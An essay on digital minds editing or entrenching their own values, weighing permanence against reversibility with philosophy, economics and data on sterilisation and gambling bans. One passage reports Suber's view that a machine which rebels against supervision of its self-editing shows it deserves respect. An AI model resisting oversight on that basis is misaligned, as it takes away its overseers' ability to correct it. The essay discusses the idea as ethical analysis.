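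If the craving has been ruining the mind's health and friendships, the mind has an excellent reason to delete it, and deleting it solves the problem. The mind already wanted to be free of the craving, so its second-order desire needed no correction. Changing that desire would only prevent the mind from later wanting the craving back, and little would prompt that wish once the craving was gone. If the wish did arise, there might be a good reason for it. Some of the opioid patients in Xi'an lost their general motivation after surgeons destroyed brain tissue to remove a craving. A mind that lost its pleasure in music in a similar way might reasonably want both the craving and the pleasure back.

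A mind loses nothing by staying willing to accept restoration while the edit is going well, because no real friend will propose undoing it. Others might, just as a recovering drinker's old companions might urge him to drink again. That is a reason for the mind to be careful whom it listens to, but not to refuse everyone, which would shut out its friends as well.

There can be good reasons to destroy the stored version, but they have little to do with the harm the craving did. Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating the software of a digital mind can amount to kidnapping, since the thief could run the copy. The mind could guard against theft by leaving the copy with someone trustworthy. A copy also becomes less useful with age, because restoring it would erase every memory formed since the edit. After ten years, few minds would agree to that. Most would probably prefer to keep their present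 selves and restore only the old craving. To do this, engineers would have to isolate what the edit had changed, which may be difficult in a mind whose values are spread across billions of numerical weights.

In the devotion edit, the mind's original reason supports even less. Suppose the mind is lonely and admires the community's work with refugees. That is a reason to care about the community, but hardly a reason to become unable to want to care less, since the work might stop. Refusing restoration is worse still, because once the mind can't want to change back, friends outside the community are the people most likely to notice that something has gone wrong. The mind would be refusing their help. The stored version can still judge the community's conduct as an outsider would, and surrendering it to the community gives control of it to those with the most to lose from restoration.

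A mind may not be able to choose devotion separately from the desire to stay devoted. Frankfurt's wholehearted lover has no wish to stop loving, so a mind that installs a strong enough love may also acquire the second-order desire to keep it, whether or not it meant to. In that case, it needs good enough reasons for both changes before it makes either. It can still decide separately what to do with the copy.

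### Precise tools and poor self-knowledge

Suber is mainly interested in when other people may stop a machine from editing itself. He distinguishes shallow self-modification, such as drinking coffee to be more alert, from deep self-modification, in which a machine might rewrite itself to count a pile of two hundred objects at a glance, make certain memories impossible to recall, or believe anything as soon as it wished to. He compares gaining this power to Canada's gaining the right in 1982 to amend its own constitution without asking the British Parliament. He thinks the power gives a mind that consists of running code almost total freedom, limited mainly by its hardware and the problems that no computer can solve.

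The same power makes new kinds of accident possible. Suber expects a machine's tools to be more exact than its knowledge of itself, so a misplaced parenthesis could leave it paralysed or ignorant, and perhaps unable to understand or repair the damage. He remarks that human life would change profoundly if a typing error could put us into infancy or a coma. In one of his examples, a machine botches an attempt to cure its migraines and becomes a mind that can't stop giving itself migraines, even though they still hurt.

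That machine at least suffers, so it or its friends have a reason to look for a remedy. If it had also removed its ability to want its old self back, it would still have the headaches but would not want to become again the mind that was trying to cure them.

Suber argues that a self-editing mind could change the commands that create and run its neural network, as well as the network itself. This is a reply to the objection that neural networks are safer than ordinary code because small changes usually make them only slightly worse.

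Exact tools don't help a mind want the right things, either. Suber calls a machine reform-minded if its wish to be rid of a desire is stronger than the desire, and reform-averse if the desire is stronger. As with human beings, circumstances largely determine which kind it is. A reform-averse machine could entrench a craving by deleting only its wish to be rid of it. It would then feel as settled as a machine that had cured itself, but Suber thinks it would be less free, because it would have less to deliberate about.

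In Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic" (1990), a man similarly alters his own conscience. Giving his name as Mark Carver, he illegally buys a brain implant that suspends his moral objections to murder for three days. The implant alters a belief that the rest of his thinking then takes for granted, as arithmetic does its axioms. He uses the time to shoot Anderson, who murdered his wife, Amy. Dynamic Subspace's *Artificial Self-Creation in the Science Fiction of Greg Egan* (2014) interprets the story and Egan's novel *Diaspora* as explorations of whether permanent changes to one's personality are reckless or inspired.

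Carver buys the implant because of Anderson, and that reason no longer applies once Anderson is dead. It could not justify a permanent implant, which would leave him with no objection to killing anyone for the rest of his life. But a time limit on the implant would not protect Anderson. Suber likewise points out that an edit that lapses automatically can still lead to permanent harm, so he suggests that a machine might experiment on itself only when it can't hurt others or has no important work to do.

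### A chain of edits, each with consent

Another danger is what Suber calls "desire surfing." A mind edits itself to satisfy one desire and, as a side effect, acquires a new one. It then edits itself to satisfy that desire and acquires another. Suber sees no reason why this must stop, and thinks it could lead the mind to a desire it would once have found abhorrent. For example, a machine that set out to become less narcissistic might end up willing to use violence to get its way.

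Suber doesn't think such chains of changes are always bad. A machine that sets out to find the secret of joy and decides that tranquillity is better has learned something. Many sane adults are happy to have become people their younger selves would have deplored. He thinks that if a mind consents to each step beforehand and harms nobody else, much of the basis for condemning the result disappears. Outsiders who stopped it would be letting its earlier decisions overrule later ones that were just as competent.

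Suber allows an exception in a footnote. If a mind has a desire only because of amateur surgery it performed on itself while pursuing another desire, one can treat any consent arising from the new desire as the result of mistake or coercion. This exception may cover more than he intends, because every new desire in his chain is a side effect of an earlier edit, and he is writing about machines that understand themselves poorly.

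People also acquire good desires as side effects, as when someone takes a job for the money and comes to love the work. But that employee can still get bored and resign. Legitimacy may depend on whether the mind could have gone back at each step. A mind that entrenches each new desire before acquiring the next cannot undo any of them, even though it agreed to them all.

### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes a simpler chain. Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But he accepts a million dollars to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent, because he would still be unlikely to kill anybody and the money could save lives. He can then get another million for taking another pill, and so on.

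Suppose Gandhi decides at the start that he can be certain of keeping to his ideals only if he retains at least 95 per cent of his original pacifism. He wants to take five pills, collect $5 million and stop. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already down to 95 per cent and cares slightly less about pacifism. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to five points more murderous, so the one at 95 will go on to 90, and the one at 90 to 85. After a hundred pills he has $100 million and is killing people in the streets of Delhi without reluctance.

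Gandhi could foresee all this and refuse the first pill, just as Pettigrew could stay off social media altogether. But he would be giving up $5 million for a change in himself that he thought acceptable. Alexander's solution is to set a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The number is arbitrary, but it works as a boundary once he has committed to it. Alexander adds that the Gandhi at 95 will be eager to use the same method to hold himself at 90.

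This is the strongest argument for letting a self-editing mind bind itself permanently. The later Gandhis are calm and competent, and each consents to the next pill, so nobody could stop them for being ill or tempted. His original values also don't return. Alexander compares the pills to playing a computer game for ten more minutes, again and again, until the sun rises. But that player is miserable at work the next day, whereas a Gandhi with no pacifism left would regret nothing. Only the original Gandhi wants the limit at 95, so he has to set it before he takes the first pill.

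However, the limit binds him much less than an entrenched edit would. It restricts what he may do to himself but leaves his desires alone, so after five pills he would still want a sixth. It also applies only to pills, so years of argument could still persuade him that violence in self-defence is sometimes right. An entrenched edit to his pacifism would leave him unable to want to give it up, whatever he learned. Gandhi could also bar himself from going below 95 while remaining free to take a pill that brought him back to 100.

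A mind drawn to a community could use a limit like this. It might make itself slightly fonder of the community and permanently bar itself from directly editing that affection again. If it later became devoted, this would be because of what happened while it lived there.

The edits must not change whatever enforces the limit. Alexander's pills affect only Gandhi's reluctance to murder, so he still keeps his oaths and values his possessions. If the pills also made him care less about his oaths and possessions, neither an oath nor the threat of losing his possessions would stop him from taking more. A digital mind could avoid this problem by giving someone else control of its editing tools.

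A harder problem is that a digital mind may have no clear line between editing and learning. If it learns from conversations by adjusting its weights, each one changes it a little. A ban on all further changes would stop it learning, and a narrower ban might be easy to get around by arranging the right conversations. Suber leaves open whether education counts as deep change, but a mind that wanted to bind itself would have to decide whether it does.

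### Restoring a contented mind

Suppose a mind has already gone down such a chain and is happy with the result, but its friends still have a copy of the original. Suber thinks whether they may restore it depends mainly on its competence. Most people would stop the man in Standing and Lawlor's example, who doesn't know that the bridge is damaged. But if an 85-year-old with cancer refuses chemotherapy because she prefers a shorter and more comfortable life, most people would respect her decision, even though that harm is also irreversible. So irreversible harm doesn't by itself justify overriding someone's choice.

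If an edit has left a mind unable to understand its situation, its friends might restore it, just as they might sober someone up before he joined the army. But if the mind is competent, restoring it would be paternalism, however much its friends regret what it has become, as in Suber's comparison with the religious convert.

A mind could deal with this in advance by writing what Suber calls a living will. The will would authorise others to restore the mind's back-up if the edit went wrong, and it would need to define "wrong" clearly enough that the decision was more the mind's than theirs. Suber is unsure whether this is paternalism with consent or not paternalism at all. The will is a kind of Ulysses contract, so it would have to meet Franklin-Hall's condition that the earlier instructions still express the later mind's values.

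If the mind is still willing to be restored, its friends may not need the living will. They can tell it what they have noticed, and if it agrees to go back, they override nobody. If the earlier self gave up that willingness, it also left its friends to choose between leaving the mind as it is and forcing a competent adult to change back.

The mind could test the edit on a copy first. Suber calls the original Hal 1.0 and the edited copy Hal 1.1. Hal could then keep whichever version he preferred, keep both, or make the same changes to himself. But each version might want to erase the other, and if both are people, that might be murder.

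Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a mind could observe the effects of a later change and then approve or veto it. This helps because the edit may have produced the edited mind's opinion of the change, but not the saved version's. A drawback is that the saved version has never lived with the change.

Stored copies can also make a change more permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how a government could build an AI system to enforce its constitution, keep the system's original weights, and reload them occasionally to check that later versions had not drifted. A community could similarly keep a copy of a member made just after the devotion edit, and use it to restore the member's devotion whenever it faded. Friends with a copy made before the edit could use it to reverse the change.

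Suber ends without a general rule. A self-editing machine has a freedom that human beings lack, and he thinks anyone who limits a freedom must justify doing so. But the machine is also vulnerable to sudden, severe and irreversible harms that human beings don't face, which is a reason to intervene. He considers whether the machine's power over its own desires could settle the question, but a reform-averse machine would use that power to protect its craving. He concludes that the machine's freedom and vulnerability make the question harder without helping to answer it.

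Suber weighs freedom against vulnerability for self-modification in general, but the balance differs among the four choices. The argument from freedom is strongest for changing the value itself, since that change gives the mind most of what it wants. The other choices usually add little benefit and make it harder to recover from a mistake, so the argument from vulnerability is strongest against them. Someone could therefore consistently respect a mind's decision to delete its craving and still try to talk it out of destroying the copy.

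### Proving one's loyalty

Some people would make edits permanent to satisfy others. MacAskill expects that people will probably be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely one day, and thinks this is clearest for digital people. A religious zealot might make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. A political extremist might adopt an irrevocable preference for his party to show his loyalty. MacAskill thinks even ordinary communities might put strong pressure on their members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views the community considered racist or communist.

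To prove her loyalty to a group, a member has to make the choices that usually benefit her least. Installing a devotion she can remove proves little, because she could remove it soon afterward. The others will be convinced only if she can't want to remove it, won't accept restoration, and has handed over her backup copy.

The pressure can grow as more members give in. Suppose a community has 100 members, of whom 20 have doubts about it and 80 are loyal. Half of the loyal members are happy to make the edit, and the other half would rather stay free to change. At first 60 people decline, and a third of them are doubters. If 20 of the cautious loyal members give in to avoid suspicion, 40 people still decline, and half of them are doubters. If another 15 give in, 20 of the remaining 25 are doubters. The share of doubters among those who decline has risen from 33 to 80 per cent, although nobody's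 opinion of the community has changed. Eventually the doubters may make the edit too, and the community will lose the members most likely to notice its faults.

A mind can also end up permanently committed without intending to. MacAskill notes that some preferences include a wish to keep them. Someone might choose to want to obey a religious teacher, and also to want to keep that preference. He could still have a stored copy of his earlier self and the full legal right to return to it, but he would probably never do so. For similar reasons, MacAskill thinks "lock-in" is poorly defined as a state that nobody can escape, because that definition leaves out cases where powerful people could change course but never will.

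MacAskill finds this kind of self-editing worrying if the people who do it will hold power for an extremely long time. Until now, death has limited how long one person's values could dominate a society, but digital minds do not age. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If Stalin had also entrenched his values, neither his death nor a change of heart would have ended the regime.

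Such a ruler could defend himself with the argument for Gandhi's limit, saying that he thinks his values are good and wants to protect them while he still cares about them. MacAskill understands the appeal, since few people would want to risk a later fascist takeover, but he points out that a fascist would feel the same way about liberal democracy. Permanence can also make powerful people less dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman count lasting promises among the benefits of mental modification, and neighbouring countries might be relieved if a ruler made himself unable to want a war.

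Still, anyone living under a ruler has a reason to object to him editing or entrenching his own values, apart from protecting him from himself. Suber makes the same distinction with a machine that flies an aeroplane. Its passengers may forbid it to experiment on itself because an accident could kill them, so they don't need to show that the experiment would be bad for the machine.

### Consent produced by design

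Suber ends his essay by suggesting a way to recognise a machine that deserves to make its own decisions. Mill thought that people of strong character would rebel against interference for their own good. So if a machine demands the right to edit itself without supervision, and rebels when refused, Suber thinks we will know that it is the kind of person who demands our respect.

A mind built to be compliant would fail this test, and would also be likely to consent to whatever its makers proposed. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that informed consent can't reliably protect even AI systems as capable as a human adult, particularly when someone has engineered that consent. If there were a market for unusually compliant workers, one such mind could copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass. They also think we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if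 those minds would approve of being created. *Digital Minds*, an essay on research questions in this area, describes a happier case in which conscious minds serve humans as "willing thralls", and suggests that this might still be a kind of moral tragedy even if they consented enthusiastically.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, asks what would be wrong with creating such servants. To make the case as favourable to their makers as he can, he supposes that the servants are roughly as intelligent as people, enjoy their work and never have to do anything immoral. They may leave at any time but never will, because they want only to serve. Bales still thinks making them this way would impair their autonomy, because of both what they want and how they came to want it.

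A servant of this kind wants to vacuum because somebody else wants a clean room, and all its other desires depend on other people's in the same way. Bales compares it to a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants, but she still has many wishes of her own, whereas the servant has none. Bales argues that people lack self-respect if all their desires derive from someone else's, because they do not respond to their own value.

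He objects to how the servants came to have these desires because their makers chose the desires for their own benefit, and so treated the servants as tools. He isn't objecting to every desire with an outside cause, since all desires have one. Being unable to lose a desire doesn't always impair autonomy either. People arguably can't shed their desires for food and warmth, but they have many other desires as well.

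Bales admits he may be wrong to assume that AI systems need what human beings need. He also discusses only minds that want to serve from the moment they exist, and leaves aside brainwashing that overwrites earlier desires. But his arguments can be applied to self-editing. If a mind turns itself into a servant without anyone's encouragement, nobody has treated it as a tool, so the only remaining objection is to what it wants. Whether that objection applies to the devotion edit depends on what the mind becomes devoted to. A mind that cares about the community's work with refugees can tell the leaders that they are doing the work badly, but one that wants whatever the community wants has desires nearly as derivative as those of Bales's servants.

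One defence of creating willing servants is that they would otherwise not exist, and that a happy life of service is no worse for them than no life at all. Bales replies that an act can be wrong even if nobody is worse off. For example, it can be wrong for a husband to change his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table. The defence is also hard to apply to a mind that edits itself, because that mind would have gone on existing with its old desires.

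A company could also design minds that would be likely to choose devotion for themselves. Suppose the law forbids companies to install devotion in anyone but allows adult minds to install it in themselves. A company could build lonely, trusting minds, wait until they were legally adults, and then offer them the edit. It might not have to guess which traits would work. Bostrom and Shulman point out that experiments on exact copies of a mind could reveal its psychological weaknesses, and that whatever worked on one copy could then be used on all of them.

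The company could explain the edit truthfully, and most of these minds might still accept it. But the company would have chosen, for its own benefit, the traits that led them to accept. Bales objects to something much like this in the making of willing servants. An interviewer who asked each mind only whether it understood and wanted the edit would miss this problem, so she would also need to ask why the company had made the mind lonely.

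## What permanence buys and what it costs

Even when an interviewer is satisfied that a mind wants an edit, and that nobody made it lonely in order to sell it one, the mind still has to decide whether to make the edit permanent. Most of the benefit comes from the edit itself. A mind that deletes its craving for alcohol stops wanting the next drink even if it could later restore the craving, so the case for permanence depends on what it adds to a reversible edit.

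### Trust, rest and immunity

Permanence can add other people's trust. Schelling calls it a paradox that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself, and explains that other people act on what they expect of us. He mentions a textbook that stresses a corporation's right to be sued as well as its right to sue. Few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue. Similarly, if a digital mind's craving once led it to steal computing time from its neighbours, they may let it back onto shared machines only if they are sure the craving won't return.

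The neighbours would be just as safe, though, if the craving could return only with their consent, just as a lender is secure when only the lender can cancel the debt. Permanence adds trust only when there is nobody suitable to control whether the change is reversed, or when people fear that whoever has that power will die or take a bribe. Even then, it adds no trust if outsiders can't check that the change happened, which may be hard when nobody can read the mind's values directly.

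Permanence can also end the need for vigilance. A man who has given up gambling may spend years avoiding certain streets, even if he never gambles again. An ordinary, reversible value edit would remove most of that burden by removing the desire, but he might still worry that he would someday undo the edit. This worry should be slight for the craving edit, because a mind without the craving has little reason to want it back. It could be greater for the devotion edit, since a devoted mind may dread losing its devotion, much as a happily married man dreads falling out of love.

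The third benefit is protection against pressure to change back, which Schelling calls immunity. Suppose a mind once had an overwhelming urge to please its employer and deleted that urge. If the employer knows that the mind could restore it, he can threaten the mind or cut off its income until it does. If nothing he does can make the mind want the urge back, threats are pointless, and he may not bother to make them, but only if he believes they won't work. He could also restore an old copy by force, and the mind's inability to want the urge back wouldn't prevent that.

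Offering people a way to bind themselves permanently can also expose them to pressure to use it, which is the objection Schelling finds strongest. He describes a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to sterilisation. He also imagines couples being able to give up the right to divorce when they apply for a marriage licence. A fiancé who declined would have to explain why, and Schelling asks who could believe that anyone had given up the right voluntarily.

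### The price of closing an option

A mind that makes an edit permanent loses the ability to revise it in light of what it learns later. Economists have a way to measure that loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to decide whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it will be worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in a simple two-period form.

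Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide next year. In the long run the dam will be worth 12. The untouched valley will be worth either 20 or nothing, with equal chances, and next year everyone will know which. The valley's average value is 10, so a government that compares only averages will build the dam now. If it waits, it can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 20 and build the dam if it doesn't, for an average of (20 + 12)/2 = 16. The ability to wait is therefore worth 4, and the government should build now only if having the dam a year earlier is worth more than that.

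If *V* is the value of the valley and *D* the value of the dam, the option value is

E[max(*V*, *D*)] − max(E[*V*], E[*D*]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. It is the difference between choosing after learning the facts and choosing beforehand. It can never be negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a keen gambler should wait too. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, simply used the averages.

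The OECD names three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. All three apply to a mind considering whether to entrench an edit. The mind also loses less by waiting than the government does, because it can make an ordinary version of the edit today. If it delays the entrenchment for a year, it gives up only that year's extra trust, rest and immunity.

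This argument supports waiting to entrench an edit, not waiting to make one. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But a mind can learn what life without its craving is like only by trying the edit, and if the edit is reversible, it can still restore the craving afterward.

The sum also depends on next year's decision-maker wanting the same things as today's. Suppose the official in charge of the valley comes to love dams so much that she would build this one whatever the valley was worth. The average then falls back to 12, and the option is worth nothing even though it remains legally open. A mind that installs a strong devotion may be in the same position. If no news about the community could lead it to use a saved copy, the copy is worth nothing to it.

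### Flexibility against temptation

Most people like to have choices even when they expect to use only one of them. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, modeled people who never prefer a shorter menu to a longer one with all the same options and more, and who may prefer a menu with both fish and meat to a menu with either alone. He showed that, under fairly mild conditions, such people choose as if unsure what they will want later.

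Uncertainty about one's future tastes can't be the only reason to value flexibility. A mind planning a permanent edit to its values can be certain what it will want, because the edit will settle that. But it may know what it will want from its community in thirty years without knowing whether the community will still deserve its loyalty.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, studied people who sometimes prefer the shorter menu. One of their examples is a person who wants a vegetarian lunch but expects to crave a hamburger at noon. They show that the choices of such a person reveal three things: how she ranks meals when she commits herself in advance, how much each meal tempts her, and what it costs her to resist. In their formula, a menu is worth

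max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*),

where *u* is how good a meal is by her considered ranking, *v* is how tempting it is, and each maximum runs over the meals on the menu.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and the hamburger has *u* = 6 and *v* = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. If both are on the menu, she still orders the vegetarian dish, because 10 is more than 6 + 3, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value to 10 − 3 = 7. If the hamburger's *v* were 5, she would give in, because 6 + 5 = 11 is more than 10, and the menu would be worth 11 − 5 = 6.

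This explains why someone with excellent self-control might still pay for a commitment device. A value edit works differently. If she deletes her craving for hamburgers, *v* falls to zero and the full menu is worth 10 again, so she can have an easy lunch without giving up a wide choice. She therefore has less reason to want other restrictions, including one on reversing the edit.

Binding is harder to design when a person expects both temptation and new information. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider someone deciding how much her later self may spend. The later self will know how urgently she needs money, which nobody else can verify, but will also care too little about the future. The earlier self should fix every later choice if no new information is coming, and leave every choice open if there will be no temptation.

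With both, the answer depends on their relative sizes. Suppose there are only two possible levels of need, and that money in hand is worth twice as much when the need is urgent as when it is ordinary. Let *β* be the fraction of the future's proper weight that the later self gives it. Amador and colleagues' result implies that if *β* is above a half, the earlier self should let her later self spend more when the need is urgent. Below a half, she should allow the same spending in both cases, because a later self with that much bias would claim urgency every time.

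When there are many levels of need, they show that the best arrangement always includes something like a minimum amount of saving. The later self may choose freely above the minimum but may not go below it, even by claiming an extreme need, because somebody who wants to spend more than any real need could justify must be yielding to temptation. Gandhi's limit of 95 per cent works much like this minimum.

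They also note that the problem disappears if an outsider can verify the need. The two selves could then agree to release the money for a medical bill but not for a whim. John's savers could have benefited from a rule like that, since their bank recorded a missed payment the same way whether the cause was a sick child or a lapse of will.

Their analysis treats the earlier self's ranking as correct, which is what Parfit's Russian and his wife disagreed about. It also assumes that the later self is biased towards breaking the commitment, as a drinker is. But a devoted mind is biased towards keeping its commitment, so if it needs any binding, it needs one that makes it re-examine the community from time to time.

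### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented figures shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a mind makes a binding change and has a 0.1 probability of later needing to reverse it. If it needs to but can't, it loses 100. Suppose too that if it can reverse the change whenever it likes, it has a 0.3 probability of doing so wrongly, through temptation or pressure, and losing 20. The second loss is smaller because the mind can usually make the change again.

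A third arrangement allows reversal only after a wait and with an outside party's agreement. Suppose this cuts the probability of a wrongful reversal to 0.05 and allows 80 per cent of needed reversals.

| Arrangement | Loss from wrongful reversals | Loss from needed reversals that don't happen | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 10 |
| Freely revocable | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
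| Release after a wait, with an outside party's agreement | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 | 3 |

Permanence is the best of the three arrangements only if the benefits it adds, beyond whatever trust and rest the third arrangement also provides, are worth more than 7. Someone who mainly fears temptation has no reason to choose it, because the wait and the outside party already deal with most of the temptation.

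The ranking doesn't depend much on how many of the needed reversals the outside party allows. Even if it allowed only a fifth of them, the expected loss would be 9, still less than under permanence. It would have to allow more than half to beat free revocability. The probability of needing a reversal matters much more. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected loss would be 1 under permanence and 1.2 under the third arrangement, so a mind could reasonably choose permanence even for a small gain in trust. Deleting a plainly harmful craving might be such a case.

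A long life undermines this exception. Suppose the chance of coming to need a reversal is only 1 per cent in each decade. Over fifty years, the chance that it happens at least once is about 5 per cent. Over a thousand years it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent. The mind would also have much longer to live with the mistake. If the need lasts once it has arisen, a person who binds themselves for fifty years can expect to spend a little over one of them wrongly bound. A mind that binds itself for a thousand years can expect to spend about 370.

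The chance of giving in to temptation or pressure also adds up, and over a thousand years a mind would probably undo a freely revocable change at some point. So a long life is an argument against both permanence and free revocability. The steady 1 per cent risk is also a guess. The risk from the craving edit might fall after the first few decades, once any side effects had appeared, while the risk from the devotion edit might rise as the community's founders died or left.

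### Regret after sterilisation

People rarely make deliberate, permanent changes to themselves in large enough numbers to measure the results, but sterilisation is an exception. Schelling understood that psychiatrists were uneasy about sterilisation for the convenience of people too young to know how they might feel later, and the evidence partly supports them.

Susan Hillis and colleagues published the best-known figures on regret in 1999, from an American study of more than 11,000 women who had their fallopian tubes closed. They estimated that about 20 per cent of those who had the operation at 30 or younger regretted it within 14 years, compared with about 6 per cent of those who had it later. A later US national survey found a narrower gap, about 13 per cent compared with 7.

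These figures support using 0.1 in the calculation as a reasonable order of magnitude for a serious and permanent choice. They also show that the probability depends on who is choosing. Young women have more years ahead in which they might meet a new partner or lose a child, and they know less about what they will want. Both problems would be greater for a digital mind in its first months.

Still, about four in five of the younger women did not regret it. Refusing them all would have wronged the majority, some of whom would have had pregnancies they did not want. And regret does not prove that the decision was a mistake, because a woman can wish she had another child and still think she decided well with what she knew. In the same study, an estimated 14 per cent of women asked about reversal within 14 years, but only about 1 per cent had it. Reversal surgery is expensive and often fails,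 so many women who wanted to undo the operation had no realistic way to do so.

The United States also introduced a safeguard, after doctors had sterilised many poor women, often Black, Latina or Native American, without proper consent. Since 1979, a woman whose sterilisation is paid for by a federal programme such as Medicaid has had to be at least 21 and to wait 30 days after signing the consent form, with exceptions for premature births and emergency surgery. The wait gives her time to change her mind, but it also causes some women to miss the operation, which surgeons often perform just after a birth. In 2010, Thurman and Janecek reported that 47 per cent of women who asked for sterilisation after a birth and did not get it were pregnant again within a year, about twice the rate among women who had not asked. The waiting rule was only one of the reasons that women who asked for the operation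 did not get it.

### Missouri's lifetime ban

Missouri lets people with a gambling problem put themselves on a list that bars them from its casinos, and anyone on the list who enters one can face a criminal trespassing charge. Regulators said the scheme was the first of its kind, according to the News Tribune. When it started in 1996, signing up was for life, but the state later gave up that permanence.

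In December 2011 Missouri's gaming commission voted to let people leave its list of self-banned gamblers after five years. St. Louis Public Radio's *Mo. relaxes casino ban for problem gamblers* (2011) reported that 11,427 of the 16,148 people on the list, about 71 per cent, would be able to apply when the rule took effect the following March. They needed only to send in a one-page petition, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Self-banned gamblers get chance to test their luck again* (2012).

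The commission's chairman, Jim Mathewson, said the aim was to let people do what was best for themselves, not to bring more money into casinos (Missourinet, 2011). Officials also had a practical reason. In KBIA's *New rule lets people take themselves off casino exclusion list* (2012), a spokeswoman said many people had told the commission that a shorter ban might be more inviting. On the first day the removal forms were available, she was also getting calls from gamblers who wanted to join the list.

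If she was right, the calculation above leaves out the people whom permanence scares off but a weaker binding would have helped. The Filipino stop-smoking contract may also have scared off such people. A lifetime ban may help people already determined to stop the most, and hesitant people not at all.

It is also doubtful how much the ban's permanence contributed to its success. In a 2010 study, Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people four to ten years after they had joined Missouri's list. Most were gambling less and had fewer problems. But about half of those who had tried to enter a Missouri casino since signing up had succeeded, so the researchers credited the act of signing up more than the enforcement of the ban. This evidence is weak because the researchers had tried to reach 419 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been doing better than the rest.

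The Missouri Gaming Commission's *How Do I Get on the Problem Gambling List?* describes the current casino ban as lifetime exclusion with the option of removal after five years, so the ban continues until the gambler asks to end it. The commission then has to confirm the removal in writing, and each casino may still keep the person out. Someone who leaves the list and signs up again can never leave a second time. The commission automatically removes people from the state's newer sports betting list after five years.

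The rule about signing up twice is easier to defend than the original lifetime ban. Someone who has left the list and then asked to return has learned something about how they behave when free to gamble. In the illustrative calculation, if the probability of a wrongful reversal were 0.6 instead of 0.3, a freely revocable binding would lose 12, and permanence would be better. But under the rule, nothing people learn after returning can change their status, and another five-year wait would protect them nearly as well.

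Mississippi lets gamblers ban themselves for any period from five years to life, with no early release, according to the Mississippi Gaming Commission's *Self Exclusion FAQ*. Unless they chose life, the ban ends automatically when that period is over. Gamblers still have to predict their own needs, but only for the period they choose.

For gamblers, a ban that continues until they ask to end it is probably better than one that expires on a set date, because a recovering gambler may forget the date and find the casino open to him on a bad evening. The opposite is true of an entrenched edit, which leaves a mind unable to want its old values back. That mind will never ask to end the edit, so the edit will end only if it has a set end date.

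### Safeguards for a mind that won't ask

By this calculation, a right to ask for release would do little for that mind. Suppose the third arrangement releases the mind from its edit after a wait and an outside review, but only if the mind requests it. A mind that has made an entrenched edit never makes that request. It therefore makes no reversals, wrongful or needed, and its expected loss is 10, the same as under outright permanence. A company could still truthfully advertise such an edit as fully reversible on request.

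Protection therefore has to come before the edit, from a date set in advance, or from other people.

A waiting period is the simplest protection before a permanent edit to one's values. Schelling observes that the law mainly uses delay to guard against an impetuous self that gains control long enough to act but not long enough to outlast the wait. He also suggests that if people often made contracts shortsightedly, the law could require them to ratify each one three times at intervals. The same rule would suit a mind that wanted to make itself permanently devoted after hearing one moving speech.

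A waiting period doesn't help with a mistake made calmly, or with a threat that will still be there in thirty days. The mother in Los Angeles could have waited a month and would still have faced jail. Waiting also can't reveal what a person can learn only by living with the change. For a digital mind, even the length of the wait is unclear. A mind that runs fast might think for the equivalent of years in thirty days, while a paused mind would not think at all. The rule would have to count the time the mind spent awake and able to talk to people who disagreed with the plan.

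A mind can learn things from a temporary trial edit that it cannot learn by waiting. It could install its devotion for a year and have its old values return automatically, as Suber suggests for risky changes in general. It would then remember being devoted and could judge the experience by values the devotion no longer shaped. This meets much of Paul's worry about choosing a state that one knows only from other people's descriptions. It also restores what made buying Pettigrew's app sensible, because the mind gets its original ranking back and can use it to judge the change.

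The trial has to be long enough to show slow effects, such as the loss of motivation among the opioid patients in Xi'an. It may need to last for years, as the Catholic Church's temporary vows do. The mind must also be unable to cancel the expiry date while the edit lasts, since a devoted mind would want to cancel it. Someone else would have to control its editing tools or keep the instructions for ending the edit.

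Trials have a weakness when the edit removes a craving. Once the craving returns at the end of the trial year, the mind may no longer be willing to delete it, so it could lose a good edit as easily as escape a bad one. It could guard against this by agreeing beforehand that the edit will resume after a month unless it objects on two separate days. It would then have a month to reconsider with the craving back, and one bad evening would not be enough to cancel the edit.

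No trial can show how a community will behave decades later. But a mind could treat every period of devotion as a trial and let the edit lapse every ten years. It would then spend no more than about ten years at a time devoted to a community that had stopped deserving it. Each lapse would give it some weeks to see how much of its attachment remained without the edit. Friendships and shared work would probably survive, and it would be useful to learn if nothing else did. However, other members could not rely on its devotion beyond the next lapse, and some of them would be waiting at the end of each decade to persuade it to renew the edit.

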